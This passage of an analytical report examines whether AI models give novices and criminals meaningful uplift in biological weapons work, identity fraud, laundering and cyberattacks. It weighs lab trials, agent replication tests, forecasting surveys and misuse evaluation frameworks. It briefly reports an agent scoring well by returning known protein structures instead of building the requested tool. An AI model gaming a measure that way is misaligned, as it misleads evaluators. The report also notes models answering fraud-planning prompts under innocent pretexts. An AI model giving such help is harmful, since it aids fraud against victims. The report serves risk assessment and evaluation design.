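| Measuring out small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed the core sequence, but the model group did better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than the same result across 22 independent comparisons, because people who get ahead at an early step tend to stay ahead at later ones. After accounting for the order of the steps, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped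 people progress, depending on the task.

Model users' completion rate was about a fifth lower than the comparison group's (5.2% against 6.6%, a ratio of 0.79). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut completions by three-quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half. If two more model users had finished, their rate would have been 7.8% and the ratio 1.18.

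Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, but far fewer did. At the success rate they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks. The result suggests that access to models multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the analysis's assumptions are sound. For these models and users, a modest gain is therefore likely, though there may have been no gain, and a fivefold gain is very unlikely.

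The trial can't show whether doing better on single steps had no effect on completing the whole sequence or an effect too small to detect. The percentages suggest where the model group fell behind. About 14 of its members produced the virus, a task open only to people who had succeeded in growing cells. Ten of those 14 missed the core sequence because they never assembled the DNA. In the internet group, about nine people produced the virus, and four of them missed the core sequence for the same reason.

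### What the trial left out

Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory. Participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, but they did not have to buy anything, set up equipment or get past a supplier's checks. They also received ready-made starting materials for later tasks, so nobody had to make the product of one stage work in the next. The trial therefore tests skill and advice but provides no evidence about access. Someone without a laboratory would presumably do worse than either group.

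Other conditions made the trial harder than real life. Participants could read discussion forums but not post questions, and they had no access to email or messaging. They also had to stop after 156 hours, while a determined offender could continue for months.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a researcher working on the trial. It adds that such an experiment measures both a model's ability and its users' skill in using it. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. More practised users might have gained more, although Hong and colleagues found that neither heavy use nor uploading pictures predicted success in growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. If people learn hand movements best by watching them, a chatbot would have difficulty improving on free videos.

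### Better results on a computer

Novices gained much more from AI when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biology test sets and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Average accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and more than 17% with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. The researchers describe the group with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On one virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts without models scored 22%.

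Models alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%, so the novices failed to use much of the help available to them.

On one long virology problem, models made no measurable difference. The organisers had given everyone the research paper on which the problem was based, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this did the work for which people would otherwise have used a model. A document was apparently a good substitute for a chatbot. (Some models also refused to answer, and participants' instructions lacked a section, so this result is less reliable than the others.)

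The two studies used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models more than tripled novices' scores on written problems, so a lack of bench skill could explain the poor laboratory result. But the tasks were different, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how far their findings carry over to a laboratory.

The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues provides little evidence on whether ChatGPT helps novices with laboratory work. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory without laboratory experience tried a common biological procedure, five with ChatGPT and five with only the internet. Three of the ChatGPT users finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the internet-only users. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a result at least that favourable to it about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four ChatGPT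 users and three internet-only users had finished, although the paper's text also implies that only two internet-only users ever did. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so these totals overstate what novices could do alone.

During preparations for the pilot, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and sound kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The version in the final study seemed to avoid this mistake, but its answers were so long that some people thought it slowed them down.

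### How much of the skill barrier was bad advice

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published a second analysis of the Active Site trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) compared participants' conversations with the models with the laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on DNA assembly, the one task on which the model group did worse. Before touching any equipment, participants had to choose the right pieces from a stock and a method that would join them, which is desk work that a good model should be able to do.

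In the original count, 56 of the 60 model users who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. Many had also requested wrong materials and then used those at the bench, so the count made it look as though most people knew what to do but could not do it. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted according to what each person used in their last attempt.

| Model users | Original count | Recount |
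|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a plan that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, and 17 failed with a workable one. Nearly two-thirds of the failures were therefore certain before any lab work began. The success rate of 41% is an upper estimate of novices' hands-on ability, since people who chose well may also have been better at lab work.

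Part of the apparent skill barrier therefore came from the models, which often gave wrong advice, and developers can fix that. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes separate tests in which leading models matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented technical procedures. The models had mixed results on tasks that required creativity, and they could not automate the whole process.

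By a rough calculation, better advice might have doubled the number of people who assembled the DNA. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have assembled it. But only 14 people in the group produced the virus, so at most 14 of 77, or 18%, could have completed the core sequence, which is still almost three times the internet group's rate. Producing the virus would then be the bottleneck, unless the better models also helped with that.

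However, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the newer models' advice but did not test people following it. Even by their count, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, so hands-on difficulties stopped more than half of them. Only another laboratory trial could show how many of those who failed would succeed with a current model's help.

### Can novices learn the rest?

SecureBio had already argued in October that inexperience is a poor defence. Jia and colleagues object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier, because the skills it covers take very different amounts of time to learn. They think a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a long procedure and recognise common failures, and years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. They also think the simplest route to causing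 harm needs only the basic skills.

American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. Many people can therefore learn laboratory work, but most of these students presumably had teachers and a working laboratory. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its novices had no teacher. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Yet only one in fifteen completed the core sequence, so a novice's success at one skill is a poor predictor of whether they can complete the whole sequence.

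*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* offers the strongest reply to SecureBio on that last point, although it appeared before SecureBio's article. It attributes much of the difficulty to integrating the stages of a weapons programme and building an organisation that lasts. A person may manage every stage separately and still fail to make them work together. The Active Site trial cannot refute this, because it supplied materials at each stage and so removed most of the problem. Second Thoughts argues more simply that AI can contribute less, "at least for now", if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel and years of practice.

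This reply is most convincing for a state programme or a large group that wants a reliable weapon, and weaker for an attacker who needs only one success and does not mind failing often. The two sides disagree mainly about what the simplest dangerous project requires, which is hard to settle in public because a detailed answer would help attackers.

On the last day of 2025, RAND had published a more alarming assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial only partly supports this. With models of that period, novices did seem to get further through the steps, but no more of them completed the whole process.

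Scientists may also be a greater concern than novices. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that all five cases of risky biology research Anthropic disclosed that September involved scientists. A trial with beginners cannot show how much a model helps scientists, who already have bench skills.

### AutoDNA, a laboratory run by AI agents

Automation could also remove users' need for hands-on skill. Writing in *Nature* in 2026, scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents plan experiments from plain-language requests and operate the instruments. Its demonstrations included improving DNA synthesis, and storing a digital message in DNA and reading it back.

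People still did much of the work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) notes that they built and configured the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked its supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals, and the researchers did not test how much a novice could achieve with the system.

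Even so, with AutoDNA, somebody at the laboratory must have the skill, but the person who requests an experiment need not. For a would-be attacker, the scarce input would then be permission to use such a laboratory, which depends on how carefully its operators check requests. AutoDNA simulates its instrument instructions before running them, which can catch mistakes such as taking a measurement before the sample is in place, but the simulation is not a check on whether the experiment is dangerous. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, says the laboratory would need a dedicated security plan that includes explicit human authorisation.

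Rodriguez and colleagues, quoted in Turner's *November 2026 links* (2026), write that if tacit knowledge really is an insurmountable barrier, biosecurity efforts should focus more on insiders and on AI agents that misuse contract research companies or cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers. Novices who can't do the laboratory work themselves have a reason to look for a person or system that can do it for them.

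### From laboratory success to outbreak risk

No experiment can measure how much a gain in laboratory skill would add to the risk of an outbreak, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median estimate was a 0.3% chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. After learning the result of the Active Site trial, 26 of the 65 people who took a second survey lowered their estimates, nine raised them and the rest left them unchanged.

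The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks. Their median risk estimate then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, which Parry and colleagues describe as a doubling. In this scenario the model group's success rate is 400% higher than the internet group's, while outbreak risk rises by 133%, about a third as much (or a quarter if the risk exactly doubles). This fits the idea that the need for other inputs offsets much, but not all, of the gain in laboratory success.

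However, the estimate covers more than deliberate attacks by novices. "Human-caused" includes accidental laboratory leaks, and trained scientists or states could also cause an outbreak. If a fivefold rise in novices' success multiplied only the risk from novices by five, that risk would have to be a third of the original total to produce the forecasters' increase. The forecasters may have believed this, or they may have reasoned that models able to help novices so much would help experts too. In that case, the figure doesn't measure how much of the rise in novices' skill carries through to the risk of an outbreak.

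These forecasters also have a mixed record. Before they knew the trial's results, their median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected only 7% of model users to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, so they considered the fivefold case remote. They predicted this before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much bad advice had contributed to the failures.

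The survey shows that informed people consider laboratory trials relevant to outbreak risk, and roughly how much a striking result would change their minds. It does not show that they are right about the risk, and their initial estimates differed widely, with a quarter of forecasters at or below 0.005% and a quarter at or above 1%. Estimates were closer in the second survey, but participants had seen one another's forecasts by then, and people can converge on a wrong answer. An outbreak with a 0.3% annual chance would happen about once in 330 years, and one with a 0.7% chance about once in 140, so what happens in 2028 will reveal little about which estimate was better.

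## When AI supplies the missing input, or the offender already has it

A shortage of bank accounts, skills or materials limits misuse only while offenders cannot get round it. The fourth premise of the general argument is that AI cannot supply the scarce input and that the offender does not already have it. This premise can fail if AI can produce the input, if somebody sells it, if the offender already has it, or if the offender wants to do a kind of harm that doesn't require it.

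### Forged identities and real bank accounts

Opening a bank or cryptocurrency account online usually requires an identity document, and often a live photograph or video, all of which generative AI can forge. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, warned banks that criminals had opened accounts under false identities, apparently made with AI, and had used them to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds. This counts directly against the premise, because receiving accounts are the input that seems to have limited password thieves in the 2000s. FinCEN gave no totals, and the banks only suspected the use of AI, so the warning does not show how common the practice is.

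Forgery also appears to be cheap. TRM Labs found a vendor charging about $3,000 for a one-year package of deepfake tools, and Disrupts' *Fintech built its front door around a face* mentions a deepfake fraudster who opened 46 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. Someone who bought the package and opened as many accounts would pay about $65 for each. A money mule who keeps 10% of a $10,000 transfer costs the thief $1,000. These figures come from different crimes and years, and the $65 leaves out the fraudster's time. Still, a gap this large would give a gang good reason to prefer forged customers wherever a bank's checks let them through. Forgery makes it easier to replace human account holders with AI (it raises the elasticity of substitution between them), so better models can add more harm.

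More recent figures are hard to interpret. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) reports that Entrust, which sells identity checks, found a 165% rise in deepfake detections in a year. A count of detections leaves out the fakes that got through. Suppose a company caught 100 out of 200 fakes last year and 265 this year. If it still catches half of them, 265 got through this year, up from 100. If the total rose only to 300, 35 got through. Successful forgeries could therefore have become much more common or much rarer.

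Banks can restore some of the scarcity because they keep control of an account after opening it. FinCEN reports that banks often discover forged documents on a second review, and that suspicious payments lead them to others. A hypothetical gang that opens ten accounts a day, each lasting 30 days, has 300 at any time. If AI triples the rate to 30 a day but the bank closes each account after ten days, the gang still has 300. But if the gang moves each payment on within an hour, it does not need an account to last ten days, so 30 new accounts a day are three times as useful as ten unless the bank acts before the money leaves.

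Better detection of fakes may also lead offenders to return to using real people's videos and identities, because software that looks for generated faces won't flag a real one. CyberSec24 describes criminals who replay genuine videos stolen from the person they are impersonating. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) reports research by the identity-verification company Socure suggesting that offenders exploit genuine identities to evade traditional checks.

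A model might also help offenders recruit real people as money mules. It cannot hold a bank account itself, but recruiting a mule largely means persuading someone that an odd job is legitimate. In the app experiment by Gressel and colleagues, volunteers complied with a model's request far more often than with a person's. Installing a harmless app is a much smaller favour than lending a bank account, so this is only weak evidence that models could recruit mules. If models prove good at recruiting, they could ease the shortage of accounts without any forgery.

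New AI laws may not help banks much. In *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, Jakimenko (2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act should include rules on identity verification but doesn't. Jakimenko founded a deepfake detection company that would probably benefit from such rules.

### Rebuilding a withheld biological tool

Some developers of specialised AI tools for biology withhold their code or restrict who can use it, partly to prevent misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that this protection may fail if an AI agent can reconstruct the tool from limited public information.

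In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), AISI and SecureBio tested whether four coding agents could rebuild selected functions of three tools. For each attempt, an agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool, but no internet access. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool on a single measure, as a percentage of the original's score. The table gives Claude Opus 5's average score over three attempts with the full paper, and the average cost per attempt across all the agents.

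| Tool | Code withheld by its developer? | Score relative to the original | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed molecular design tool | Yes | 101% | $13 |
| ProteinMPNN (designs protein sequences) | No | 110% | $19 |
| RFdiffusion3 (generates protein structures) | No | 23% | $31 |

An agent could score above 100% without building a better tool, because it could concentrate on the one measure that counted. On RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three, no agent clearly succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but it returned known protein structures instead of training a tool to generate new ones. The failures may be due more to a lack of computing power than to a lack of ability, since the developers' own training code scored zero under the same limits.

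The molecular design tool was the only one whose developer had withheld its code. All four agents matched it, even when they had only the abstract, and the researchers saw few signs that the agents were recalling details from their training. This is bad news for developers who rely on secrecy, but the tool was the simplest of the three. The test also measured only the share of outputs that were valid molecules, which does not show whether any of them would have the desired biological effect. The success with ProteinMPNN is also less informative than it looks, because 17 of the 24 attempts showed possible signs of recall.

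The agents did supply engineering, which used to require scarce experts. Muthupandiyan and colleagues mention that retraining AlphaFold2, a well-known program for predicting protein structures, took dozens of academics. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents can also handle a user's first steps with existing biological tools, which could reduce the expertise needed to operate them.

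Data may then become the limiting input, because the researchers gave the agents the training data, and a real offender would have to find it. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that leaving dangerous data out of a protein model's training weakens the targeted ability, but that further training may restore it. In GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a non-expert with a coding agent got around such a filter in a weekend, though the researchers thought the resulting risk was probably low because better models were already public. Withholding data can make it scarce only if people can't easily get it elsewhere.

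A bank can close a fraudulent account, but nobody can take back a tool that runs on an offender's own computer. Companies that make DNA are more like the bank, because they can check every order and update their screening software. AI can redesign a dangerous protein in ways that this software may not recognise. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening programs after their makers had patched them to catch such redesigns. Two reliably detected even short fragments of redesigned sequences, and the other two did better once upgraded. The checks adapted, but Horvitz still considers new screening methods urgent.

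Controls on chemicals can be slower to adapt. Regulators usually list the ingredients of illegal drugs one substance at a time, so a slightly altered version may be legal until they add it. TRM Labs reports that analysts are concerned AI could speed up the design of such variants, but it has not observed this.

### Renting what the offender lacks

An offender who cannot make or recruit an input may be able to rent it. Hughes and colleagues describe how cybercrime became a service industry. People first sold tools that were hard to use, then charged customers for help running them, and eventually found it more profitable to sell the tool and the labour together. Different groups now specialise in services such as breaking into systems or renting out networks of infected computers.

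Where such a market exists, an offender can buy the scarce input, and AI can help them afford it. Suppose a launderer keeps half of the proceeds. A fraud that brings in $1,000 leaves the gang $500, so if wages and contact accounts cost $600, the gang loses money and gives up. If a model cuts those costs to $250, the gang earns $250 on each fraud and can afford the launderer, even though the model does no laundering. The gang also doesn't need savings to pay the launderer, who takes a share of the proceeds.

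A rented service adds to total harm only if its suppliers can take on more work. Launderers may be unable to, but sellers of AI-generated identity kits can easily produce more. The kits TRM Labs found on sale include passports, proof of address and lawyers' letters. Criminals also use forged identities to pass a second identity check when an exchange has frozen their funds, so the same service can help at two points in the cash-out.

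Prices again give some indication of what is scarce. TRM Labs reports that a ransomware kit requiring no programming sold for between $400 and $1,200 in 2025. The smallest ransom demanded in the case of the 17 organisations, $75,000, would have bought more than 60 of the most expensive kits. If software were all a beginner needed to collect such a ransom, sellers could charge far more for it. Buyers may doubt that the kit works, that they can get into a company's systems or that victims will pay.

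They may also doubt the seller. In 2026 Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in forum scams, mostly by people pretending to resell access to Claude. A beginner with no trusted suppliers may lose their money.

### The Stand-Alone Complex

Hughes and colleagues call the extreme version of this market the "Stand-Alone Complex", after the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*. In this scenario, which is hypothetical and not a forecast, someone buys a package of AI agents that does the work of a whole gang with little supervision. At the other extreme, which they call "Vibercrime", offenders use coding assistants for individual tasks while the organisation of cybercrime stays much the same.

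They found no packaged gangs in forum threads up to December 2025. In their 2026 sample, the limited discussion of agents was mostly about tedious administration and running bots. They give three reasons why such changes come slowly. Cheap scripts already work. The underground has no research budget, so it mostly adapts technology that companies and governments have already developed. Fitting a new tool to a particular business takes time, and many experiments fail before they grow.

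The forums reveal little about organised crime groups or states, which have more money for custom systems and less need to advertise them.

Even the owner of a working package would still need other inputs. Hughes and colleagues expect packaged gangs to compete for infected computers, servers and payment infrastructure. They also expect some human labour to remain, partly because the tools would be unreliable and because platforms and police would keep responding. Someone who owned a package that reliably made money would also have little reason to sell it, unless the buyers had something the seller lacked, such as bank accounts or a willingness to risk arrest. If packaged gangs do go on sale, that may be a sign that other inputs are still scarce.

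### North Korean cryptocurrency theft

Some offenders don't need to buy anything. TRM Labs attributes about $600 million in cryptocurrency theft, 61% of the worldwide total, to North Korea in the first half of 2026. Nearly all of it came from two operations in April, which took about $285 million from Drift Protocol and $292 million from KelpDAO. In both, the attackers got in by deceiving people, without any new technical exploit.

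AI can help offenders deceive people. TRM Labs reports that North Korean IT workers use AI to invent identities, improve stolen photographs and get through video interviews, so that they get hired and can later steal from their employers. Laundering has changed much less. Thieves still move the money through services that connect different blockchains, swap services that require no identification, and exchanges. A group that already has these routes can use better access to victims to steal more, at least until the routes reach capacity.

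It is unclear how much AI contributed to the April thefts. TRM Labs says nobody has shown that AI wrote the exploit code behind the year's largest thefts, and it describes AI's benefit to infiltration only as potential. The case therefore shows that some offenders already have the supposedly scarce input, but not how much AI helped them.

A well-resourced group may gain less from a model at any one step, because it already employs good writers and programmers, but more of that gain can reach the final result. Suppose a model doubles a novice's performance at one step, but only 5% of the improvement carries through to the final result, for an end-to-end uplift of 5%. If an established group improves by only 15% at the same step but 80% of that carries through, its end-to-end uplift is 12%, and it was already causing far more harm than the novice.

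An average over all offenders can hide a large benefit to one group. TRM Labs' figures imply that everyone except North Korea stole about $384 million in those six months. If, hypothetically, AI had raised North Korea's takings from $400 million to $600 million and helped nobody else, total theft would have risen by about a quarter, from $784 million to $984 million. Yet a survey that weighted every hacking group equally would have found almost no uplift. The same problem arises in biology when researchers test only novices.

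### Harm without payment or an audience

A scarce input also doesn't limit an offender whose aim doesn't require it. Someone who only wants to destroy a company's data doesn't need a launderer. The table shows how the list of required inputs shrinks when the aim changes.

| Aim | What the offender can do without | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Extort money from a company | Nothing on this list | Access to its systems, a credible threat, a victim willing to pay, a way to cash out |
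| Destroy the company's data | Payment, cash-out, a cooperative victim | Access to its systems, and a victim without good backups |
| Sabotage equipment | Payment, cash-out, a cooperative victim | Access, and knowledge of how the equipment works |
| Harass one person with a fake sexual image | Payment, cash-out, a large audience | A photograph, and a way to reach the victim or people who know her |

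JadePuffer's first attack failed as extortion because no payment could have recovered the files, but it would have worked as sabotage. The remaining inputs for data destruction are mostly technical, and AI agents are improving at technical work.

Motive may then become the scarce input. Few people want to wreck a stranger's computer system for no gain, and those who do will have no proceeds to pay for help. A launderer may accept a share of the takings, but someone selling access to a company's network will probably want money in advance. These limits constrain individuals more than governments, which can fund sabotage from their budgets, and they weaken as AI agents make each attempt cheaper.

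Many people have a grudge against somebody they know, so a lack of motive does little to limit harassment. Hughes and colleagues saw forum users sharing methods that use AI text and images, mainly for harassment, fraud and small money-making schemes. An offender who already has a photograph of the victim and their contact details may lack only an image generator that will produce the image they want. In that case, the model's safeguards matter more than anything a bank or laboratory supplier could do.

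### Which limits improving agents are likely to weaken first

The fourth premise is most secure when someone other than the offender controls the scarce input and can refuse or withdraw it. It is also more secure when a higher price would not increase the supply much, and when the harm cannot happen without the input. These conditions mostly hold for a novice who needs a laboratory and controlled materials, but not for a state hacking group with its own laundering routes.

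As agents improve, they will probably first weaken the limits that come from a lack of information, such as technical advice, software and the expertise to operate it. This has already begun. Rodriguez and colleagues show that models' laboratory advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, and agents in the AISI and SecureBio test rebuilt functions of two biological tools for less than $20 an attempt. The need for staff may weaken next, as agents take over more of the conversation and administration that a gang's workers now do.

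It is harder to predict how long remote identity checks will limit misuse, because forgers and banks are both improving. Limits that depend on a physical material or a real person's consent should last longer, although models may become good at persuading people to lend their accounts. The need for bench skill also seems likely to last, except where people can hand the work to an automated laboratory like AutoDNA.

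## How to design an uplift evaluation that counts the other inputs

An evaluator testing whether a model weakens any of these limits has to decide what the imagined offender already has. Four published designs for measuring misuse, covering fraud, hacking and large-scale attacks, make different assumptions about this, and none treats cash-out as a separate step that can fail.

### Fraud tests that grade a chatbot's answers

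*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft. The researchers, at the UK's AI Security Institute, worked with police and policy specialists to divide each offence into six stages: planning, gathering intelligence, falsifying an identity, engaging the victim, evading detection and scaling up. A fixed script asked the model an opening question and a follow-up at each stage, for a total of 12 prompts in a row. One version of the script stated the criminal purpose openly, and another asked for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as preparing a talk on security.

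Another language model graded every answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measures whether a criminal could use the material as it stands, with 1 for a refusal, 2 for generic information and 4 for something ready to use. "Information access" measures whether the tested model gathers information better than a web search would. Across 20,088 test configurations, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2 on actionability, and only 5.6% scored 4 or more. On information access, 67.5% scored 1 or 2.

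The choice of model affected actionability more than anything else the researchers varied, but more capable models did not score higher. Under the innocent pretext, a small version of Llama 3.1 retrained to remove its safeguards had the highest predicted actionability score, 3.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model, scored 1.45. The AI Security Institute's summary of the tests, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, concludes that safety training, not capability, determines the risk. That follows from the scoring, since a model that refuses gets 1 however capable it is. The tests therefore measure how readily a model complies at least as much as how well it can help.

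The summary also goes further than the paper's figures support when it attributes almost all the ready-to-use answers to open-weight models (which anyone can download) with weakened or missing safeguards. The two models without safeguards gave ready-to-use answers 22.5% of the time, but they supplied at most a seventh of all answers, so they can account for only a little over half of the ready-to-use ones. The rest came from models whose safeguards nobody had removed.

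The design has a larger gap as a measure of fraud, because nobody receives or launders money in any of the six stages. Mai and colleagues wrote separate scripts for an unskilled individual, a technically skilled individual and an organised group, but the type of offender made very little difference to the scores. This is unsurprising, because it changed only the wording of the prompts and gave the organised group no accounts, staff or launderers to use in the test.

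The tests also covered only text, so they left out forged documents, which Mai and colleagues say appear in 30% of false applications for bank accounts. Forged documents are one of the few scarce inputs that a model might supply to a fraudster. The baseline was web search, but experts judged what the searches would have found instead of running them.

### DeepMind's search for costly stages

Mai and colleagues cite an objection to tests of this kind from Lukošiūtė and Swanda's 2025 paper, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. As Mai and colleagues summarise it, a test that measures only what a model can do may misjudge the risk, because it leaves out how far the model cuts costs, lowers barriers to entry or helps an attack to scale. The three models in that study complied with most requests but were only moderately accurate on complex tasks.

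Google DeepMind had published a framework built around costs in the same year. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger is a collapse in the price of stages that used to demand time, money or rare skill. They compare their method to the way economists measure inflation with a basket of goods. It has four stages:

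1. Assemble a basket of typical attacks. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types, including phishing and malware.
2. Find the bottlenecks, which they define as the stages that present attackers with significant hurdles. They used records of past intrusions and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage.
3. Design tests that measure how far a model reduces the cost of those stages, for example in time taken or expertise needed.
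4. Run the tests and combine the results into a score for the change in the cost of attacks.

The team chose attacks for the basket partly because AI seemed likely to help with them, and concentrated on stages held back by ingenuity, time or specialised skill. That is sensible for a defender deciding what to watch, but the average saving across such a basket will overstate the average saving across all attacks.

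DeepMind's bottlenecks are also not quite binding inputs, because a stage can be expensive without limiting output.

The framework follows a seven-stage model of intrusions from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which ends with "actions on objectives", such as copying the victim's files. A spy can stop there, but an extortionist still has to collect a payment and launder it into spendable money. In an invented example, an extortion attack costs $10,000, of which $4,000 goes on the seven stages and $6,000 on laundering. An AI model that halves the cost of the seven stages reduces the total to $8,000. This saves the attacker 20%, but the framework would show a saving of 50% because it leaves out laundering.

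The scores are out of date. In early 2025, the team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. The method will stay useful longer, and adding the price of laundering would be a modest change for attacks that aim at money.

### A formula in which AI only saves time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* sets out how a developer might argue that a protected AI assistant adds little risk. It calculates risk as

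R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The chance of success after an offender has worked for a time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how long offenders are willing to work. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. Uplift is the value of R with the protected assistant minus its value with no assistant. (The published equation for the second value contains the success curve for an unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

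The formula treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose an offender would need 30 days to reach a given chance of success with an unprotected assistant. If getting around the safeguards takes another 20 days, they reach that chance on day 50, and some offenders will have given up by then.

According to the safety case, some of its six assumptions are false, but a developer can make all of them conservative. The fourth is that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, so the number of attempts, the damage and offenders' patience are the same with and without the assistant. This assumption suits a lone novice whose main difficulty is learning what to do. It doesn't cover a model that leads more people to try, makes each success more damaging or obtains something the offender lacked.

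Ignoring an assistant's effect on the number of attempts can greatly understate uplift. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each success causes $1 million in damage, and the assistant raises the average chance of success from 2% to 3%. The formula gives an uplift of $100,000. If the assistant also encourages five more people to try, expected harm rises from $200,000 to $450,000, an uplift of $250,000. Assuming 15 attempts in both cases looks cautious but gives only $150,000, because it counts the five extra attempts as if they would happen without the assistant. A conservative estimate therefore needs separate numbers of attempts with and without the assistant.

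The success curve has to account for scarce materials. If an attack requires a material that only 5% of offenders can get, the curve for all offenders can never rise above 5%, however long they work. A model that only saves time brings offenders to that ceiling sooner, while one that helps them find a supplier or a substitute raises the ceiling. The experts who estimate the curve could allow for either effect, but readers cannot tell which they included unless they say so.

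### Nine cyber risk models and a missing limit

The risk models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 let the number of attackers change. They cover nine types of attack, from invoice tampering by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each type, the researchers estimate the four quantities that determine expected harm (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage), first without AI and then with AI models able to solve progressively harder hacking problems. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing several steps, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it.

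Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the nine types, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each expert had 50 estimates to make, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight types, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they instructed to play five different specialists.

On the type that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the total increase in risk was in some comparisons more than ten times the simulated one. The agreement on probabilities is only partly reassuring, since both groups could be wrong. The groups disagreed most about the quantities that non-technical inputs influence most.

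The human experts did discuss non-AI inputs. Some argued that the hardest barrier for a newcomer to ransomware is being accepted by an established group, and mentioned that one such group, LockBit, had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could manage alone with old, published code. The experts' estimates combined these opinions with everything else, so nobody can change the assumption about deposits without asking the experts again.

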